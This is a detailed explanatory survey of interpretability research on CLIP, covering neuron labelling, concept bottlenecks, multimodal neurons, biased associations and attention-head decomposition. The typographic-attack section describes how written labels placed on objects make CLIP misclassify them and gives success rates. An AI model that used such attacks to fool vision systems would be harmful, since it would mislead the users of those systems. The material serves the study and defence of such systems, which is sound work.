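CLIP suited interpretability research because researchers could download it, the methods they already used on image classifiers worked on its image encoder, and its output is easy to split into parts and compare with words. Developers also built CLIP into many other systems, so findings about it might apply to those systems too. Researchers had looked inside other vision-language models before CLIP, but those studies mostly recorded what information a model contained or how it scored on a test, not how its parts produced an answer.

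### What made CLIP convenient to study

Researchers outside OpenAI could examine CLIP's neurons because OpenAI published the model's weights. In March 2021, two months after announcing CLIP, OpenAI released the weights of two more versions, RN101 and RN50x4, to support interpretability research. It also added every neuron of RN50x4 to Microscope, its online catalogue of what neurons respond to. Open weights alone do not explain the turn to CLIP, because Tan and Bansal (2019) had already released code and weights for LXMERT, another vision-language model.

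A better explanation is that existing tools worked on CLIP. Its image encoder receives no text, so researchers could treat it like an ordinary image classifier. OpenAI used two standard methods. Feature visualisation adjusts an image's pixels step by step to raise a neuron's activation. The other method collects the dataset images that activate the neuron most. OpenAI called such techniques "directly applicable to CLIP" and used them to find neurons that respond to one concept in several forms. LXMERT is harder to study this way because its image input is a set of vectors from a separate object detector. To synthesise an image for one of its neurons, a researcher would have to work back through the detector as well.

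CLIP's output also has a convenient form. Because the image vector is, apart from normalisation, a sum of contributions from the encoder's parts, its dot product with a text vector splits up in the same way. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the score of image I with text T as

$$S(I,T)=\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}A_{i,l,h}(T)+\epsilon$$

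Here $A_{i,l,h}(T)$ is the dot product of the text vector with what head h in layer l adds from image position i. The remainder ε contains the contributions of the MLP blocks and the initial class token. A researcher can therefore calculate how much each head and each patch adds to the score for a text such as "a dog".

CLIP's text encoder gives researchers a vocabulary for describing directions in the embedding space that images and text share. They can compare a direction with the embeddings of thousands of phrases, which later made it possible to give attention heads text labels.

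Interest in CLIP also grew because developers used it as a component of other models. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu et al., 2025) uses CLIP as its example of both a text encoder in image generators and an image encoder in generative vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text.

Of these reasons, the fit with existing tools has the most direct support, since OpenAI named it when publishing its study of CLIP's neurons. The importance of the others is inferred from the methods researchers later used.

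### Vision-language models before CLIP

ViLBERT, LXMERT and UNITER are transformers from 2019 and 2020 that process image regions and words together, with attention passing information between them. In May 2020, eight months before CLIP's release, Cao, Gan and colleagues published *Behind the Scene*, a study of UNITER and LXMERT that they called the first known thorough analysis of such models.

Cao and colleagues found that UNITER's summary token, which plays a similar role to CLIP's class token, gave more attention to the words than to the image. They also found that some of UNITER's 144 attention heads connected image regions with the phrases describing them. For animals, the strongest head gave the correct phrase an average attention weight of 0.285, compared with 0.139 for a random phrase.

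Cao and colleagues then trained probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. A probe using the attention weights of all 144 heads could tell whether a phrase described a given image region only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes did far better at naming the type of thing a matching phrase and region referred to, such as a person, an animal or clothing. Accuracy was 75% from the attention weights and about 94% from the vectors in single layers, compared with 12.5% for guessing. But Cao and colleagues caution that the phrase alone can reveal the type.

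A successful probe shows only that the model contains the information, and the model might not use it. Attention weights are similarly limited, because they show where a head takes information from but not how that information affects the output. To find out, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing the head and checking whether the answer changes.

Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021), in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, tested only the model's final judgement of whether a sentence matched an image. They collected over 48,000 image-sentence pairs. In the mismatched pairs, only one word of the sentence was wrong for the image. For example, a sentence about a girl lying on grass might come with a picture of a girl sitting on grass. Their main model, a close copy of ViLBERT, averaged 73.4% when the object differed, 67.0% for the subject and 60.8% for the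 verb.

The average for verbs hides a strong bias towards answering "match". The model accepted 94% of the correct pairs but rejected only 28% of those with the wrong verb. A version trained on a smaller, hand-annotated set of captions rejected 55.5%, so noisy web captions were probably part of the problem. *Beyond Image-Text Matching* (2024) disputes the conclusion that such models understand verbs poorly. It had models fill in a hidden verb, and they got it right in more than 75% of captions. That test may be too easy, since the rest of a sentence often narrows down the verb. Neither test can show where in the network information about an action gets lost.

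Researchers had already probed other vision-language models, and even examined their attention heads, before they turned to CLIP. But CLIP was the starting point for research that identifies what individual components respond to and traces their effect on the output. OpenAI's 2021 study did this for neurons and used the results to predict which images would fool the model. Because it predicts behaviour, the study comes much closer to meeting Sharkey and colleagues' standard.

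### CLIP-Dissect and MILAN

Researchers also began using CLIP to describe other networks. Network Dissection (2017) compares the image regions that activate a neuron with regions that people have labelled pixel by pixel, so it can only find concepts that someone has labelled. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaced the human labels with CLIP's similarity scores. It needs the network under study, a set of unlabelled probe images and a list of possible concepts, usually the 20,000 most common English words.

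1. Run the probe images through CLIP's image encoder and the words through its text encoder. Take the dot product of every image with every word. This gives a table with one row per image and one column per word.
2. Run the same images through the network under study. For each neuron, record its average activation on each image, which gives one number per image.
3. Compare the neuron's list of numbers with every column of the table. The word whose column matches best becomes the neuron's label.

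The result depends heavily on how step 3 measures a match. Cosine similarity works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng's preferred score for word t and neuron k is

$$\sum_{x}\log\left[1+m_k(x)\,(p(t\mid x)-1)\right]-\lambda\log p(t)$$

The probability $p(t\mid x)$ is the one CLIP assigns to word t for image x, out of all the words on the list. The weight $m_k(x)$ is 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most, falls steadily to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. Images with zero weight contribute log 1 = 0. A word loses about 6.2 points if CLIP gives it almost no probability on the top image, and about 3.5 if this happens on the hundredth, so a single bad fit cannot rule it out. The last term, with λ set to 1, penalises words that would suit many neurons in the layer.

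Oikarinen and Weng tested the labels on the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, where the correct label is the class name. With the 1,000 class names as the concept list, CLIP-Dissect chose the correct label for 95% of the neurons, compared with 15.9% for cosine matching. The method could also name classes missing from the probe images. With probe images that included no dogs, it found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons. It labelled two heron neurons correctly from images of dolphins and dinosaurs, because the images that activated these neurons were also the ones CLIP scored as most heron-like.

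Hidden neurons have no known correct label, so Oikarinen and Weng asked people to rate how well each label described the ten images that activated the neuron most. The average rating was 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for random labels. The ratings do not cover weaker activations, and when Oikarinen and Weng looked at the top 1% and 5% of images, many were only loosely related to the label.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a method that uses human descriptions instead of CLIP. The researchers showed people the image regions that activated each of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, and three people described each neuron. They then trained a captioning model on these descriptions to describe a new neuron from its 15 top images. To avoid vague descriptions, MILAN uses nearly the same scoring rule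 as CLIP-Dissect, favouring phrases that are likely for the neuron's image regions but unlikely for neurons in general.

MILAN can write whole phrases, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", and it uses information about which part of the image activated the neuron. CLIP-Dissect loses this information by averaging over positions, so it missed a neuron that responds to white backgrounds. But MILAN does poorly on things not covered by the human-written descriptions it was trained on, and it described brass instruments as noodle dishes. In Oikarinen and Weng's comparison, MILAN's labels were often too general. CLIP-Dissect was also faster, labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while MILAN took 55 minutes.

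### Concept bottleneck models

CLIP-Dissect looks for a word that fits an existing neuron. In a concept bottleneck model, the designers instead choose the concepts first and train one unit to represent each. The final prediction depends only on these units, so a user can see which concepts led to a decision and correct any that the model got wrong. The original version, from 2020, required people to label the concepts in every training image.

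In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) removed this requirement. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the important features of each class, the things usually seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. After filtering out long, duplicate and rarely visible concepts, they computed the same table of image-word scores as in CLIP-Dissect. They then trained a layer on top of an existing network so that each unit's activations followed CLIP's scores for one concept. A final layer predicts the class from these units, with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

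On ImageNet, the model used 4,505 concepts and reached 72.0% accuracy. The original network reached 76.1%, and a version with an equally sparse final layer but no concepts reached 74.4%. Some other designs have no trained concept layer and apply the final classifier directly to CLIP's scores.

### CLIP's errors in the labels

These uses of CLIP can all reproduce its mistakes. If CLIP gives a high "boat" score to any picture of open water, a neuron that detects water may be labelled "boat". Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that their method works well only on images and concepts that CLIP handles well. They found a neuron labelled "zebra" that probably detects stripes, and one labelled "underwater" that probably detects blue. The problem is worse when researchers use CLIP to label its own neurons, because the same confusion can affect both a neuron and its label, so they appear to confirm each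 other.

Oikarinen and Weng reply that users can replace CLIP with a better model without changing the method. They also have evidence that does not rely on CLIP to evaluate the labels, including the human ratings. They measured how close the labels of output neurons were to the true class names, using both CLIP's text encoder and an unrelated sentence encoder. CLIP-Dissect beat MILAN by 0.79 to 0.71 with CLIP's encoder and by 0.53 to 0.28 with the unrelated one, so its advantage did not come from using CLIP to score the labels. But this is weaker evidence about neurons that detect textures or backgrounds, because output neurons represent nameable objects, which CLIP is good at.

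More direct measurements come from work on concept bottlenecks. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP's concept labels with expert labels on three datasets. Precision, the share of assigned labels that were right, was 0.53 for birds, 0.58 for celebrity faces and 0.32 for computer-generated shapes. Recall, the share of true labels that CLIP found, was 0.58, 0.65 and 0.30, respectively.

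Kazmierczak and colleagues tested whether CLIP's score for a part of an object depends on the part being visible. They compared images of a class with the part, images of the same class without it, and images of another class that never has it.

| Dataset | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
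| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The failure rate is how often images without the part scored higher on average than images with it, so 0.50 is no better than chance. The scores fell clearly only when the class changed. CLIP seems to have recognised the bird and scored it as having a beak whether or not the beak was visible.

Errors need not ruin the labels if they are random. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that training still finds the right concept when, for every activation $f_j$ of the underlying network,

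$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\tilde c(x)-c^*(x))\,f_j(x)\right]=0$$

where $\tilde c(x)$ is the assigned label for image x and $c^*(x)$ is the true one. In other words, the errors must be unrelated to anything the network detects. Random mistakes meet this condition and average out over many images. Labelling water as "boat" does not, because the error appears whenever the network detects water.

One test of this used simple coloured shapes, for which the true concepts are known. The trained units identified concepts with 98% accuracy when a quarter of the true labels were flipped at random, but with only 56% accuracy when the labels came from CLIP. CLIP may do better on other images, since shapes on a white background are unlike most web photographs, but the results for birds and monuments suggest that its errors on photographs are systematic too.

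A model's accuracy on its main task does not reveal the problem. In the same experiment, the model trained on CLIP's labels still classified 99% of the images correctly. The final layer can learn to use whatever information the units carry, even if their names are wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that bottlenecks made of random, meaningless units did about as well on a standard image dataset as bottlenecks with the same number of named concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues' method discards units that fit their concept poorly, but it also misses these errors because it measures the fit against CLIP's own scores.

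These figures can't be used directly as error rates for CLIP-Dissect. A bottleneck learns from CLIP's scores on every training image, while CLIP-Dissect uses a neuron's top 100 images to pick one word for it. Random errors should matter little in CLIP-Dissect, but a consistent error, such as mistaking stripes for zebras, can still determine the label.

Replacing CLIP helps in some cases. Debole and colleagues also tested Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description. Its precision was 0.97 for birds but only 0.18 for the computer-generated shapes. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses no outside vision-language model. Other researchers try to correct CLIP's scores. Kazmierczak and colleagues separate the object's contribution to a score from that of its surroundings, and *CHOQOLATE* (2026) removes misleading concepts after training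 while leaving CLIP unchanged. Researchers still use CLIP's labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) used them for an experiment on learning from incomplete labels, and described them as noisy.

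## What do single neurons in CLIP respond to?

Some neurons in CLIP's image encoder respond to one concept in several forms. For example, one neuron activates for photographs of someone in a Spider-Man costume, drawings of Spider-Man, and a picture of the word "spider". Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported many such neurons in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* and called them multimodal neurons. Despite the name, these neurons receive only images, so written words reach them as pixels.

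Goh and colleagues mainly studied RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model whose image encoder is a ResNet. They looked at its last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 neurons. Each neuron is a filter that slides across the image and produces a grid of numbers, one per position. The encoder's only remaining step is an attention layer that pools these grids into the image vector.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" reports multimodal neurons in all the CLIP models examined. An earlier version of CLIP, which learned to predict the words of captions instead of matching captions to images with a contrastive loss, seemed to have similar features. Learning from captions may therefore be enough to produce such neurons.

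### Finding out what activates a neuron

Goh and colleagues used feature visualisation. They also collected the dataset images that activated each neuron most, and the English words that did so when rendered as images.

Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, trace feature visualisation to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan, which proposed adjusting an image's pixels to find

$$x^*=\arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h(x)$$

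where h(x) is the neuron's activation on image x. Fixing the image's overall size at ρ stops the procedure from raising the activation just by making every pixel value larger.

Feature visualisation works poorly for a neuron that responds to faces, logos and words, because the generated image often mixes them into nonsense or shows only one. Goh and colleagues therefore developed faceted feature visualisation, which steers the image towards a chosen theme.

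1. Collect images of the theme, such as faces, and a set of ordinary images.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from the activations of an earlier layer, g(x). Call its weights w.
3. Adjust the pixels to maximise

$$f(g(x))+w^{T}\left(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\right)$$

Here f(g(x)) is the neuron's activation, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The gradient ∇f measures how strongly each earlier unit affects the neuron, so the product estimates how much each unit contributes to the neuron's activation. The second term increases when units typical of the theme contribute more.

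Suppose two earlier units are typical of faces, each with a weight of 1 in w. The first has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.5, and the second has an activation of 3 and a gradient of zero. A simpler reward, $w^Tg(x)$, would give 5, with 3 of that coming from the second unit, which has no effect on the neuron. The faceted reward gives 1, all from the first unit. Goh and colleagues found that the faceted reward produced much better images than the simpler one. But because the researcher chooses the theme, a faceted image cannot show how much of the neuron's usual activity comes from that theme.

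Both methods focus on what activates a neuron most, which may differ from what activates it moderately. Goh and colleagues therefore divided a neuron's full range of activations, from most negative to most positive, into equal intervals and sampled the same number of images from each. They ran millions of images through the model to find enough for the extremes. A person then sorted the sampled images into categories without seeing their activations.

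The result estimates what an image is likely to show, given how strongly it activates the neuron. It does not measure how often the neuron fails to respond to images of its concept. Most images have activations near zero, so pictures of a rare subject that fail to activate the neuron would be hard to find among them.

### Spider-Man, Donald Trump and East Africa

The Spider-Man neuron responds to spiders, spider-themed icons, and heroes and villains from the films and comics. For comparison, Goh and colleagues show a neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier, that responds to photographs of faces but not much to drawings of faces or to text.

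Donald Trump was the only person for whom "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" found a neuron in every CLIP model, perhaps because OpenAI collected the training data in 2019. Among about 650 images labelled for this neuron, more than 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations from zero were related to Trump, including caricatures and campaign hats. The neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

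Some images, including photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags, gave negative activations. Only four of the labelled images were about black or gay rights, so the researchers collected 20 more from an image search. Most of these had activations about three to six standard deviations below zero. However, the network replaces negative values with zero before passing them on, so differences among them cannot directly affect CLIP's output.

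Region neurons respond to many things associated with a place, including city names, buildings, clothing, wildlife and the faces of the most common local ethnic group. Many also respond to the corresponding part of a world map, even an unlabeled one. The regions range in size from the west coast of the United States to the whole northern hemisphere. Every model that Goh and colleagues examined had an Australia neuron, but some had no neuron for the United Kingdom, which seemed to fall under a Europe neuron instead.

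RN50x4 has three neurons for parts of Africa. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for one of them, the East Africa neuron. The strongest activations came mainly from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are much more common, came mostly from images of people of African descent. Goh and colleagues suggest that a person's appearance is weak evidence of a region but is present in every photograph of people, whereas a flag is strong evidence but rare. Someone who looked only at the top images would have missed the neuron's link to ethnicity.

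### How many neurons have a clear meaning?

Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 38 of them (76%) interpretable. Another nine (18%) were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated but recognisable concepts. The researchers could not interpret the remaining three (6%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of interpretable neurons is wide, from 64% to 88%.

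That interval covers only sampling uncertainty, and the labels also depend on judgement. The "East Africa" neuron responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", though Ghana is in West Africa. Goh and colleagues estimate that about 4% of neurons are regional, or up to 8% under a looser definition.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people can predict which images activate a neuron. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The study covered 767 units from nine models, including two CLIP models. When the two new images came from the extremes of the neuron's activation range, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

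The researchers then made the test harder for two of the models, including a CLIP ResNet, by choosing less extreme images. Accuracy dropped sharply even with images at the 99th percentile of activation. It fell almost to chance when the examples were feature visualisations instead of photographs. People who have seen a neuron's top images may therefore be unable to predict its ordinary behaviour. Hand-labelling addresses this problem, but Goh and colleagues did it for only a few neurons.

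Results also depend on the layer. In both CLIP models, people did better on later layers than on earlier ones, a pattern that was much weaker in models of the same designs trained on ImageNet. Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer, where CLIP's neurons are probably easiest to interpret, so their 76% is not a reliable estimate for the whole network.

Some polysemantic neurons respond to odd combinations of concepts. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues suggest that such concepts may overlap in one form, such as similar spelling, and then extend to unrelated pictures. They do not rule out coincidence, since concepts with so many forms are bound to overlap somewhere.

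Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced the contribution of each neuron in CLIP's vision transformers through the later attention heads to the image vector. A neuron's contribution was large for fewer than 2% of images, but here too those images often showed unrelated things. One neuron, for example, pushed the image vector towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

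Gandelsman and colleagues used these overlaps to predict mistakes. They found words that shared neurons with a wrong class, then had an image generator add the things those words name to pictures of the right class. In their most successful case, CLIP chose wrongly between dog and deer for about 23 of 100 images, compared with fewer than one when they used random neurons. In the other four cases, it chose wrongly for between 5 and 8 of 100. The overlaps therefore affect CLIP's decisions, but usually not enough to change them.

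Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, returned to the last-layer neurons of CLIP's ResNets. The attention layer after these neurons has several heads, and each can use the same neuron differently. For example, a butterfly neuron paired with one head responded most to butterfly patterns on clothing. In the larger RN50x16, approximating each neuron's effect on the image vector by a single direction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, while using one direction for each neuron-head pair did not lower it. These pairs were still often polysemantic, which is one reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to look for better units than neurons.

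### Comparison with neurons in the human brain

Goh and colleagues compare CLIP's multimodal neurons with cells that Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described in 2005. Quian Quiroga's team recorded from single neurons in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her masked as Catwoman, and also to drawings of her and to her written name. Another fired for seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston but not for 80 pictures of other people, animals and places, according to *Perceptual and contextual awareness*, a review of research on consciousness.

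These cells also respond to related people. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston neuron also fired for Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. Goh and colleagues found no Jennifer Aniston neuron in CLIP, but they did find a *Friends* neuron that responds to her.

Goh and colleagues caution against taking the comparison with human cells too far. Neuroscientists sometimes call those cells "concept neurons", a term that might lead people to read too much into CLIP's neurons. Goh and colleagues prefer to think of CLIP's neurons as visual versions of the topic features in language models, which activate for a group of related words. They also note that CLIP uses a combination of neurons to represent most of the people it can recognise, rather than one neuron per person.

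Another reason for caution is that some of the human cells also respond to a spoken name, while CLIP's image encoder cannot process sound. Feucht and Bau call the analogy "a little bit weird" in their notes, because CLIP's training directly rewards matching images with the meaning of captions. They add that Gabriel Kreiman, a co-author of the 2005 study, has since come to doubt that line of research. The neurons do respond to similar things, but this is not evidence that brains and CLIP work in the same way.

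### How neurons combine

To see how CLIP's neurons could support classification, Goh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on them with ImageNet's labels. They forced most of the classifier's weights to zero, leaving an average of three neurons per class. The correct class was among the classifier's top five guesses for 56.4% of images. That accuracy is low for an image classifier, but high for one that uses so few neurons per class to choose among 1,000 classes.

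The weights also linked some related classes to the same neuron. A bird neuron counted towards bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, and another neuron counted towards a group of water-related classes. These groups roughly resemble ImageNet's hierarchy of categories, which CLIP was never trained on.

That classifier learned its weights from labelled images, but CLIP can also generate weights from text. Goh and colleagues approximated the score for an image and a text as

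$$\text{score}=\frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ contains the activations of the last-layer neurons, $x_{\text{text}}$ represents the text, and the matrix W connects them. For a given text, $Wx_{\text{text}}$ is a list with one weight per neuron. A large positive weight means that activating the neuron raises the score for that text. The formula ignores where in the image a neuron is active and treats the final attention layer as linear.

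The researchers used these weights to see how CLIP represents emotions. English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons. Using texts such as "i am feeling bored", they looked for a few neurons that distinguished each emotion from the others. "Bored" was represented as relaxed plus grumpy, "jealous" as success plus grumpy, and "intimate" as soft smile plus heart minus sick. The combination for "powerful" includes a lightning neuron, and the one for "embarrassed" includes a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012.

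These sums are tidier than the raw results because the researchers removed some neurons by hand, and they named the terms themselves. They also tested the sums by running a blank image through the encoder and artificially raising the activation of the top neuron for an emotion. The score for the corresponding word went up, so the neuron can affect the score, but the test doesn't measure how much it contributes for an ordinary photograph.

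Some of what CLIP represents does not split up this way. OpenAI staff noticed that CLIP could often tell that their own photographs were taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identified the neighbourhood. They searched for a San Francisco neuron but did not find one, and the city did not seem to be a sum of concepts such as "California" and "city". They concluded that CLIP probably held the information in another form, perhaps as a direction that involves many neurons. CLIP may therefore be able to recognise a concept even when no neuron for it can be found.

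### Harmful associations

The same methods revealed associations that could harm people. OpenAI found a "Middle East" neuron that is also associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Some of the emotion sums were also troubling. The sum for "pressured" included a neuron for Asian culture, and the sum for "confident" included a neuron for being overweight.

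Goh and colleagues checked whether the link between terrorism and Islam went beyond a single neuron. They rendered each of 10,000 English words as black text on a white background, ran the pictures through the image encoder, and subtracted the average activations over all the words. Without this subtraction, almost any two words would look similar because the pictures share the same format. The remaining vector for "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with the one for "Muslims", the highest for any word that did not contain "terror".

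These findings describe CLIP's internal representation and do not measure how often it treats people unfairly. Goh and colleagues suggest that a neuron that responds to hate speech and sexual content might even be useful, because it could help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. The neuron that responds to both gorillas and dark-skinned people cannot distinguish them, but other neurons might. OpenAI still expected such associations to affect systems built on CLIP, even after further training, and recommended checking neurons for them before deployment.

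### Typographic attacks

If the same neuron responds to an object and to its written name, writing that name on a different object might make CLIP misclassify it. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that the model was learning to read. When the team found that CLIP used text to classify images, he proposed testing this weakness. OpenAI called the method a typographic attack, and it can be as simple as sticking a handwritten label on an apple.

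To measure how well the attacks work, Goh and colleagues added the same text at eight fixed places on 1,000 ImageNet images. They used a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features, which labelled 74.2% of images correctly without the text. They counted an attack as successful if the target became the top class, and excluded images that the classifier had already assigned to that class.

| Target class | Text added | Pixels changed | Success rate |
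|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The researchers found three of these texts by looking for neurons that respond to particular words. For example, the neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs. Knowing what the neurons respond to helped them predict mistakes that nobody would expect from the class names alone. They found the fourth, "shark", by trying short class names, which required no knowledge of neurons.

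The success rates are a poor measure of CLIP's average vulnerability, because the researchers had searched for attacks that worked. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of one neuron, because added text changes the activations of many neurons, and any of them could contribute to the mistake.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measures this more broadly, using 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a handwritten note with an unrelated word. The model has to choose between the object and the word. As a control, the researchers covered the writing with the note's colour.

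Across 99 contrastive models, the writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The accuracy of OpenAI's own models fell much further, from 97.8% to 36.6% for RN50 and from 99.1% to 40.1% for ViT-L/14. Since there were only two options, these models chose the written word more often than the object. A SigLIP model still got 81.4% right. Accuracy depended on the images and captions used for training, but not noticeably on model size. Models with the same ViT-B/16 design but different training data scored between 68% and 92%.

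The captions in the training data may explain this. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) examined LAION-2B, a public dataset used to train many CLIP-style models. About half of its images contained text, and around 30% of the words in captions also appeared in the images. A model can often match such an image to its caption by reading the text in it. New models trained on more of these captions relied more on text and learned less about the rest of the image. OpenAI did not train its CLIP models on LAION-2B, but the captions it used also came from the web.

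*Reading Isn't Believing* (2021) showed that labels misled CLIP even when they were misspelled. Goh and colleagues found neurons that responded to "thank you" in several European languages, but no sign that CLIP responded to the meaning of words in Arabic, Chinese or other non-Latin scripts.

Goh and colleagues also compared the attacks with the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and make more mistakes when they have to name the ink colour of a word such as "green" printed in red. CLIP also made many errors, though it cannot take more time over a hard image as people can. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP on ten colour words in ten ink colours. When word and ink disagreed, CLIP identified the word 97.8% of the time but the ink only about 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

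When the letters were scrambled into a meaningless string, about 78% of CLIP's answers matched the ink colour, so CLIP can detect the colour of letters. Most of its errors seem to depend on a colour word that it can read, since the presence of text alone doesn't explain them.

### Separating reading from seeing

Multimodal neurons might suggest that CLIP represents a written word and the thing it names in the same way. *Language-biased image classification* (2022) raised the possibility that CLIP instead represents the word "dog" and a picture of a dog differently, and gives more weight to the word. If so, researchers should be able to remove the effect of the text and keep the rest.

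Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, first tested how closely CLIP's image encoder connects written words with the things they name. Using only this encoder, they matched photographs of scenes with pictures of written category names. The encoder chose the right one of 365 names for 15.6% of photographs, compared with 0.3% expected from guessing, so it does connect written words with what they describe.

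But CLIP could also read meaningless strings of letters. Given a picture of a string, it found the same string among 20,000 texts for 76% of real words and 62% of random strings, which it had probably never seen before.

Materzyńska and colleagues then looked for a part of the embedding that contains visual information but little information about spelling. They trained a matrix W that reduces CLIP's 512-number embeddings to 256 numbers. The training examples were ImageNet photographs, the same photographs with a random word or string written on them, and pictures of the strings alone. Training brought a photograph closer to its class name and to the copy with writing on it, and moved the copy away from the written string. It also penalised

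$$R(W)=\|I-WW^{T}\|$$

which is zero when the rows of W have length one and are at right angles to each other. Such a matrix can discard some directions of the embedding, but it cannot stretch or distort the ones it keeps. Without this penalty, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell to 12.9%.

The researchers tested the reduced embeddings on 180 photographs of 20 objects with misleading labels. CLIP identified 49.4% of the objects correctly with its original embeddings and 77.2% with the reduced ones. However, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 56.7% to 50.4%, so the reduced embeddings also lost some visual information, or at least some that CLIP uses for classification.

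They also trained a matrix to do the opposite, keeping spelling and discarding visual content. It worked best with an output of only 64 numbers, and it matched pictures of strings with the right text more accurately than the full embedding did. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was below 1%.

These results are compatible with multimodal neurons. A picture of the word "spider" can activate the same neuron as a photograph of a spider and still produce a different image vector, because it also activates other neurons. Goh and colleagues had found some that respond mainly to spelling, such as one for words ending in "-ing". Materzyńska and colleagues also used a different encoder, a vision transformer.

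Their method changes only the final embedding, so it does not show which parts of the encoder recognize text in images. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) makes this point and is one of several later studies that trace this ability to particular attention heads.

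## How do CLIP's layers and attention heads build the image vector?

Apart from normalisation, CLIP's image vector is the sum of what the image encoder's layers add to the class token. Most of the difference between one image's vector and another's comes directly from attention heads in the last four layers, and some of these heads specialise in properties such as colour, shape or place. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) found this in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* by splitting the vector into its terms and comparing each term with text descriptions. The descriptions that match a head are only a rough guide to what it does, but researchers have since used the same method to remove heads that cause mistakes.

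### Splitting the vector into a sum

After the last layer, the encoder multiplies the class token by a projection matrix P, which maps it into the shared space. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so the image vector before normalisation is

$$v=P\,z^{0}+\sum_{l}P\,a^{l}+\sum_{l}P\,m^{l}$$

where $z^0$ is the class token's starting value, and $a^l$ and $m^l$ are what the attention block and the MLP block of layer l add to it. An attention block's addition is itself a sum over heads h and positions i:

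$$P\,a^{l}=\sum_{h}\sum_{i}c_{i,l,h},\qquad c_{i,l,h}=\alpha_{i}^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h}\,z_{i}^{l-1}$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is the vector at position i when it enters the layer, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight the head gives this position, and the matrix $W^{l,h}$ determines what the head copies from it. In ViT-L/14, with 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 positions, there are 98,688 terms. Adding up a head's terms over all positions gives that head's contribution to the image vector, and adding up a position's terms over all heads and layers gives the contribution of that patch.

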